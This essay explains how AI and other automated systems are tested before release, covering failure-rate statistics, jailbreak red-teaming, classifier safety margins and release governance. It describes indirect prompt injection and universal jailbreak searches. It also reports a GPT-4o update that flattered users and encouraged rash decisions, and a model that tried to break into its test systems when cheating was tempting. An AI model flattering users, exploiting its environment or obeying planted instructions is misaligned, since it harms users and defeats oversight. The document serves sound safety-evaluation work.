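An alarm helps a patient only if a nurse or doctor responds to it, so testers have to include the staff in their tests. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. People tend to start ignoring alarms when that many are false. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total considerably, but the alerts that remained were no more accurate.

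The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study was that somebody had used the device in a way its maker had not expected. This affected 12 devices, slightly more than had software faults. Testing the software alone would probably have missed many of those problems.

Testing cars poses a similar difficulty. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, distinguishes driverless taxis from the partial automation sold to the public, which needs a person ready to take over. Supervising these systems is monotonous, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that drivers' attention lapses and that many trust the technology too much. A company that tested partial automation only with alert professional drivers would learn little about how its customers would supervise it.

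It makes sense to run the system silently first, recording its output without showing it to staff, and then compare teams that have the tool with teams that don't. The silent stage matters because alerts change behaviour. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order antibiotics, and researchers use antibiotic orders to identify sepsis, the alarm can appear correct simply because it prompted the order. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals were already relying on alerts for patient care.

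The second stage shows whether patients do better, and hardly anyone carries it out. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, counts devices cleared by the FDA.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the testers run their cases and nothing goes wrong. How much does that prove? If the system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the testers run *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

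(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, but advised using it only when there were more than 30 cases.

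With 3,000 test cases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If people use the system 200,000 times a day, it could still fail 200 times a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the company has no statistical grounds for promising fewer than 200.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 200,000 uses |
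|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need roughly 4,700 cases to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. The acceptable rate depends on the type of failure, since 1 in 1,000 would be fine for misspelt names but far too high for missed heart attacks.

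Common AI test sets are small by this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Another has 313, and a model that gave a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of getting through it without a failure.

Larger tests are possible when a computer can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes evaluations of a million trials each on variations of school maths problems. On one type of problem, two models failed 0.025% and 0.061% of the time. Both would probably get a perfect score on a test of a few hundred questions, but at 200,000 uses a day they would fail about 50 and 120 times a day. Medical cases are much harder to collect in such numbers, because someone has to establish what was wrong with each patient.

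### Driving

Road deaths are so rare per mile that, by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to be tested over very long distances. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far in *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

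That calculation assumes the cars kill no one. If they do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement would require about 11 billion miles, or around 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and limited pilot schemes.

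The same arithmetic applies to aviation. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate that from flight data alone, so regulators also have to rely on other evidence, such as analysis of how each part could fail.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has since gathered much of the evidence that was out of reach in 2016. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars drove nearly all of them after the service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and roughly four-fifths since the end of 2024. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human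 drivers would have had.

Waymo's total is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure assumes no deaths over that distance and uses the death rate for all American roads. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw conclusions about deaths and doesn't report them separately. Its comparison excludes freeways, where its mileage is still limited, and comes from cities with hardly any snow.

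The human injury rate is also partly an estimate. Many people don't report minor injuries to the police, so Waymo raises the rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74%, which is still very large. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. That is the right comparison for judging whether its taxis make the streets safer than they are now, though a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

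Independent research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the main result. Researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and crashes too minor for anyone to report, and compared the rest with police records. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

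This record is a good argument for learning from use, but a company has no such record at launch. In 2020 Waymo could not have known its injury rate nearly this precisely, so it had to rely on other kinds of evidence, as it still does when it releases new software. For example, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can test dangerous situations that are too rare to wait for, but the results depend on how accurately it reproduces the road.

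### How a good result can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. If testers make 3,000 questions by rewording 30 originals, they have closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000. Testers may also pick tidy cases because they are easier to mark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, and who or what judges the answers.

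A model's test score also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, an outside test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, reports a score of 86% when each hospital stay is counted once and 62% when every prediction is counted. When every prediction was counted, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting stays shows whether the model can identify patients at risk, while counting predictions is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

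Averages can hide a group that fares badly. If 3,000 cases without a failure include only 60 pregnant women, the upper bound on the failure rate for pregnant women is 3/60, so the test could easily miss a system that fails one in twenty of them. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, only 13 of 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and just one of those studies gave results by sex and two by age. Waymo's results also vary by crash type and city. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. IIHS found that they had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, though over so few miles that chance could explain it. Testers should decide beforehand which groups matter and collect enough cases from each, because dividing the results finely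 enough afterwards will turn up a group that looks bad by chance.

Finally, a test result applies to the version that was tested. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, according to the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, and the older miles are weaker evidence about the car on the road today. Strictly speaking, each update resets the count of clean cases to zero. In practice, most of the evidence probably still applies after a small fix, but little of it applies after a switch to a new underlying model, and somebody has to judge which kind of change each update is.

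Waymo checks every new release against fixed criteria before using it on the road, then uses the crash record as confirmation. A chatbot provider can also rerun its tests before each update, and should add new cases every time. Engineers gradually fix the failures that the old cases reveal, so the score on those cases rises faster than the system improves.

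## Testing for deliberate exploitation

A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations may be good enough for ordinary customers, who encounter the failure only by accident. Attackers search for failures, and once they find a request that works, they can reuse it or share it with others. Passing 3,000 ordinary test cases without a failure therefore suggests that accidental failures are rare, but it is very weak evidence that the chatbot can resist deliberate exploitation.

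### Repeated attempts

Suppose a method of attack works once in 1,000 tries, and each try is independent of the others. All of *n* tries fail with a probability of 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For 5,000 tries this is 1 − 0.0067, or about 99%. The attacker has an even chance after only 693.

A provider can limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. If it bans an account after 50 suspicious requests, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding with each account. But someone with 100 accounts has 5,000 attempts again, so the ban helps only if new accounts are hard to open.

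Real attack attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances of success, and a prompt that has worked once will often work again. But 5,000 versions of the same weak attack may all fail for the same reason.

Attackers can also plant instructions in the web pages, files and emails that an AI agent reads. The agent may then follow them and leak its user's data or send money. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 such attacks from its 2026 competitions on two OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts averaged 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

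In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 15 attempts would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% would probably think the model safer than it is.

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to exploit. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares each model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeeded. The attacks came from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition whose results the Institute published jointly with Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in exploit resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute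 concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

### Setting up the test

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the company can fix the flaws they find. As in tests of ordinary use, someone has to define the harm before testing starts. The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what happens when nobody does. Fable 5 is the same Anthropic model as Claude Mythos 5, but it has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 is open only to vetted partners. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards.

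Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that the hacker had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. The company's strongest protection comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past them, and added that some of the published answers didn't come from Fable 5. Part of the dispute was about what "jailbreak" means, which a definition published before the launch could have settled. Anthropic has since published a list of the cybersecurity uses it intends to block, such as ransomware, and those it intends to allow, such as debugging.

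Testers also need to know which attackers they are imitating. Anyone with an account could misuse Grok's edit button, so a plain request was a fair test. For Astra, OpenAI considered well-resourced groups, smaller operations and the takeover of trusted customers' accounts.

For its tests of Fable 5, Anthropic chose offensive tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete (*System Card*, 2026). This was a sensible precaution, because when a tester failed to get a task done, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model.

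Testers usually have weeks to find weaknesses, while attackers may have months. A company can partly make up for this by giving testers more access than an attacker would have. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply, and four outside firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A company can also make up for some of the missing time by spending more on computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. Few criminals could afford that, although the figure doesn't show how well OpenAI searched.

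Testers must be free to adapt, because a fixed list of old attacks mostly shows whether the company has prepared for those attacks. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. The UK AI Security Institute, which could change its approach during testing, found a jailbreak for single requests about hacking within a few hours.

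Testers should also attack the whole system, including its classifiers, access rules and tools, because a result for one part may not hold for the rest. The Institute needed about two more days to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak from single answers to agent work, and even then the jailbreak only sometimes got through several malicious steps and could not reliably complete long tasks. A plausible explanation from 10a Labs, another outside tester, is that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together, which a test confined to chat would have missed.

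### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of harmful behaviours. Real attacks usually take many steps, so someone with a narrow jailbreak has to find another for the next step. A universal jailbreak works for most of the steps, and for the next attack too.

To be much use to a criminal, a jailbreak must also leave the model competent, so OpenAI checks for this when it judges a finding. The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute has found draw out answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

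Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan, which paid outsiders for the flaws they found. By 5 June the public part had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two people or teams found narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

The rule of three does not apply to these attempts, because they were neither random nor independent. They came at a rate of one every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick variations on one another. A single expert with a new idea might do better than all of them.

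Anthropic lists other limits. Participants couldn't automate much because they had no access to the API, the interface that lets programs use a model directly. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after the system blocked it. Most importantly, the public bounty tested a similar set of safeguards on an older model, Opus 4.8. The private bounty on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic then paid its testers by the hour, partly to keep them interested. A bounty pays nothing for failed attempts, so reports may stop because people have given up.

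Anthropic's automated attacker had fewer limitations. It could talk to the model for up to 400 turns and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. This is good evidence of improvement, though only against one attacker, which Anthropic built itself.

"No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" means that the testers, with the access they had, did not find one. This makes an easy universal jailbreak unlikely, but it can't show that none exists, and it gives little idea of how long a better-equipped team would need. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports a total of thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch, again with no universal jailbreak, and says that somebody will probably find one eventually.

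### How long experts need

By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they had become much harder to find in some. The Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

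Seven hours of work would not deter a determined group, though the Institute expects a novice to take far longer. Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

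The results from 2026 are mixed and don't clearly extend this trend. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can search for jailbreaks, expert hours become a less useful measure, because attackers can buy computing power instead. But the technique doesn't always transfer easily to other systems. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about five days trying to apply it to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak. It got only some single answers and made limited progress with agents.

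According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's own documentation reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some of them within hours, and that these worked on long agent tasks. The hours the Institute spent on Fable 5 don't measure how it ranks against other models, even though Anthropic's result for it looks better than this one. The Institute warned against such comparisons because its time with Fable 5 was short, it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, and its findings were interim.

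### What a refusal rate leaves out

Companies often publish their test results as a percentage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the system card, OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production. A real attacker therefore faces more obstacles than the score suggests. OpenAI also wrote the fixed prompts, with the help of attacking programs, specifically to beat earlier GPT models. This means Sol's score is low partly by design, and the gap between the two models probably exaggerates the improvement. In Astra's favour, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train it.

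The percentage is also calculated per request, whereas the public should care about how many attackers succeed. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would succeed at least once 83% of the time. (This 8.5% is unrelated to the identical figure from Gray Swan, which already allows for 15 attempts.) A more demanding test in the system card uses attackers who adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt they are allowed. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

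A refusal rate doesn't distinguish an answer that repeats a textbook from one that gives working instructions for a weapon. A model could also score 100% by refusing every request, including harmless ones.

Tests of the complete system fill some of these gaps. The four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. The outside firms' finding doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria, so readers need to see the criteria to judge how much it does rule out.

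### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the provider chooses the score at which it blocks. Some harmless requests score as high as harmful ones, so no cutoff separates them perfectly. If the provider blocks only what looks clearly dangerous, it misses well-disguised attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the alternative of a *safety margin*, in which the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any of Anthropic's earlier models.

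The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only slightly shifts the line between blocked and allowed requests unlocks requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considers the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June to be one of these minor jailbreaks.

Testers should therefore count false alarms as carefully as successful attacks. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, counted false alarms when it tested Astra. With its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

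Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests about biology, 100 of which are harmful, and SecureBio's rates hold for all the requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66 | 83 |
| Harmful requests answered | 34 | 17 |
| Harmless requests refused | 999 | 4,695 |

Astra answers half as many harmful requests but refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones. For each additional harmful request it stops, it refuses about 220 more harmless ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the harmful request would have helped someone make a pathogen, but not if it would have produced an offensive joke.

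In cybersecurity, many of the people affected by the margin are defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities in their systems before criminals do. Anthropic tries to let Fable 5 fix known flaws and analyse malicious software, but it blocks penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's system with permission. It also blocks a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets some answer. This makes a wide margin much less disruptive than it would be if blocked requests were simply refused.

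Changing the threshold for blocking requests reduces either missed harmful requests or false alarms, but increases the other. A better model or classifier can reduce both. On OpenAI's general safety tests, Astra handled more harmful requests safely than Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. A company that reports a higher block rate should therefore also report how its false alarm rate changed, so that outsiders can tell whether it improved the safeguard or only changed the threshold.

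### Testing again after a repair

A repair may stop the reported prompt but not a slightly different one, or it may stop the attack by also blocking a lot of harmless use. Testers therefore need to repeat the original attack, try variations on it, rerun earlier attacks and measure false alarms again.

Anthropic's fix for the bypass from Amazon illustrates the second problem. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic concedes that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. As for variations, Penligent reports that OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks the Institute had found in GPT-5.6 before launch, but that the Institute still expected to find similar ones with more work. For Astra, OpenAI reran its past jailbreaks and tried systematic variations of known attacks. It found no significant relapse, and none of the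 variations produced a working exploit on its benchmark.

Bounties and red-teaming should continue after release because attackers will keep trying to exploit the model. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that get the model to carry out hacking tasks.

### What standard is reasonable

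Perfect resistance to jailbreaks looks out of reach at present. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve it, and OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreak exists for any model built with deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems. Both companies benefit if the public accepts this, because they are then held to a lower standard. But the UK AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, had broken every system it had tried by the end of 2025. This is strong practical evidence, though not a proof. The difficulty is in resisting attacks while remaining useful, since a system that refused every request would resist perfectly.

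Anthropic proposes a more modest aim, that jailbreaks should be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring should quickly catch those that succeed. The company says in its system card that it expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. That expectation can be tested, but whether Fable 5 met it depends on what counts as breaking the classifiers. The Institute got single answers past them within hours, but after two more days it still could not reliably complete long tasks. Trajectory Labs got an exploit for the Firefox browser past safeguards like Fable 5's, using a method that took five days to adapt to the launch version.

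Resisting attack for days is useful only if the provider notices the attack and fixes the flaw before it causes much harm. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason. The standard makes no sense for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. Anyone deciding whether to publish such a model should assume that attackers will use it without safeguards, and test what it can do without them.

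How resistant a safeguard needs to be also depends on how many successful attempts it takes to do serious damage. Grok's harm came from millions of easy requests, so even a safeguard that took each user 10 minutes to get around would have prevented most of it. If someone is seeking help towards a biological weapon, a single success might be enough, so a safeguard that one expert can get past in a week is probably too weak unless there are other barriers.

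A company should set its pass mark before the red team starts. It might require that five experts with full API access fail to complete any of ten named attacks in two weeks, and that the system refuse no more than 2% of legitimate requests. The right numbers will differ between a hospital chatbot and a model that can hack into banks.

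## Deciding whether to release, and to whom

A pass mark matters only if someone has to act on it. After testing, a company usually has mostly good results, a few worrying ones and a launch date that customers may already know. Someone then has to decide whether to release the system, in what form and to whom.

### Who decides, and by what rule

A company should write its release criteria before seeing any results, because people who have spent a year on a model can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad result. The criteria should also cover unclear results, which are common. For example, Anthropic's models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they ended. Anthropic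 (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, had a sensible default: if the company could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Someone also needs the power to refuse a release. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. They then send it, with the risk report and any internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on the policy. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. The weakness is that the chief executive runs the company and the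 officer works for it. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board could be required to approve every model above a certain capability.

A written record of dissent takes little effort to keep, and should cover what the objector feared, who went ahead anyway, and why. If the release goes wrong, the record shows whether the tests missed the problem or managers ignored it, which need different fixes. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This process doesn't quite cover a tester who thinks a model is bad even though it complies with every rule.

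### Options short of full release

A company with doubts can release a system to fewer people, or release less of it.

Restricting a system to trusted users makes sense when both attackers and defenders want its abilities, such as finding security flaws, because safeguards strict enough to stop criminals also block professionals. The company has to vet these users and monitor what they do. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, gave the same assurance.

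Companies differ over how many people to trust with access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a programme for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which includes a version of GPT-5.4 that allows more security work. A programme of that size can include small firms and volunteers, but each extra account is another that criminals could steal. Governments may also have a say in who gets access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 customers needed the American government's clearance to use OpenAI's newest model.

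A company can remove a dangerous function, or block some of its uses, and release the rest of the system to everyone. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, and X could have launched Grok's image editor without letting it alter pictures of real people. This works if the company can separate the function from the others and the safeguards hold. A chatbot's tone is harder to separate because it affects every answer.

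Releasing a system to a small group first limits the damage from flaws nobody foresaw. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 10,000. If a company releases the system to 500 million people at once, the flaw harms about 50,000 of them. If it starts with 30,000 users, the flaw harms three of them on average, and there is a 95% chance that it harms at least one. But the company has to recognise the harm. If staff notice only one case in ten, the first group has to include 300,000 people to give the same chance of catching the flaw, and on average 30 of them are harmed.

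A company can release a model to its own staff first. OpenAI did this with a long-running model and discovered failures that its tests had missed. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company added new tests based on those incidents and restored only limited staff access in July. None of these options helps much with a model that people can download.

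### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group first, and the group liked it. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company decided whether to release a model. Before a launch, OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions, had experts chat with the model, ran safety tests, and compared the old and new versions with a small number of users. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not written a release test for it.

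The test questions and the user trial both gave good results, but some of the experts felt that the model was "slightly off". They complained mainly about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results, and it decided to release the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick, but it could not reverse the decisions of anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment with the model's encouragement.

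The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it judged the trial by the same kind of ratings. The trial therefore partly measured what the model had just been trained to increase. People often like being flattered, so a more flattering model can score better. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

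OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call". The mistake was less obvious at the time, because testers often have vague misgivings and a company that cancelled a launch over each of them would release very little. But OpenAI could have postponed the update, which nobody urgently needed, while it asked the testers what was bothering them and wrote a rough test for it.

The company has since promised to treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user numbers look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. It does not name who made the April decision, or anyone who could block the next launch.

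### Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, and its terms restricted the partners to using it for cybersecurity work.

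Anthropic limited access to a new model so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. This head start lasts only until another company releases a comparable model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model in this way, and reports that OpenAI was already finalising a security product for a small set of partners.

Restricting a model can also be good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's well-publicised withholding of GPT-2 in 2019, but says Anthropic's caution may be justified. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview. OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would produce disinformation and spam, whereas Anthropic reported that its model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Simon Willison, a software developer who was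 not among the trusted partners, considered the risks credible and thought restricting access was a reasonable trade for giving defenders more time.

Anthropic explains in a footnote to the model's system card that its scaling policy did not require this decision. The policy's 2025 version had listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. Version 3.0, which took effect six weeks before the announcement, no longer mentioned them. So Anthropic made one of its most important release decisions without a published criterion. This let it act on a danger its rules didn't cover, but outsiders could not tell what result would have led it to release the model, or what would make it change its mind.

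Anthropic's general condition for wider access was better safeguards, tried first on a less dangerous model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public the same month.

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use on 24 February, the first time it had done this for any model. The check was short, and Anthropic says it found some problems in its safety processes only after employees had used the model.

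### The Astra delay

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of dangerous hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

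| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |

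In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based its first announcement on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The evidence of 1 September was more detailed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI wrote a new version with 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

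This is strong evidence that Astra was at or near the Critical level, though how many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. The evidence about safeguards is harder to assess. Besides the jailbreak tests, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. With safeguards switched off, Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Because a simulation can't cover every situation a model will meet in use, OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring that can stop a task.

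OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its pledge. It read the threshold cautiously, acting as soon as it could not rule out the danger. But it paused only part of the work on Astra, and it first called the model Critical in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient. So it never publicly acknowledged having a Critical model with inadequate safeguards, which is the situation the pledge was written for. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in in July, and OpenAI says Astra played no part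 in the break-in.

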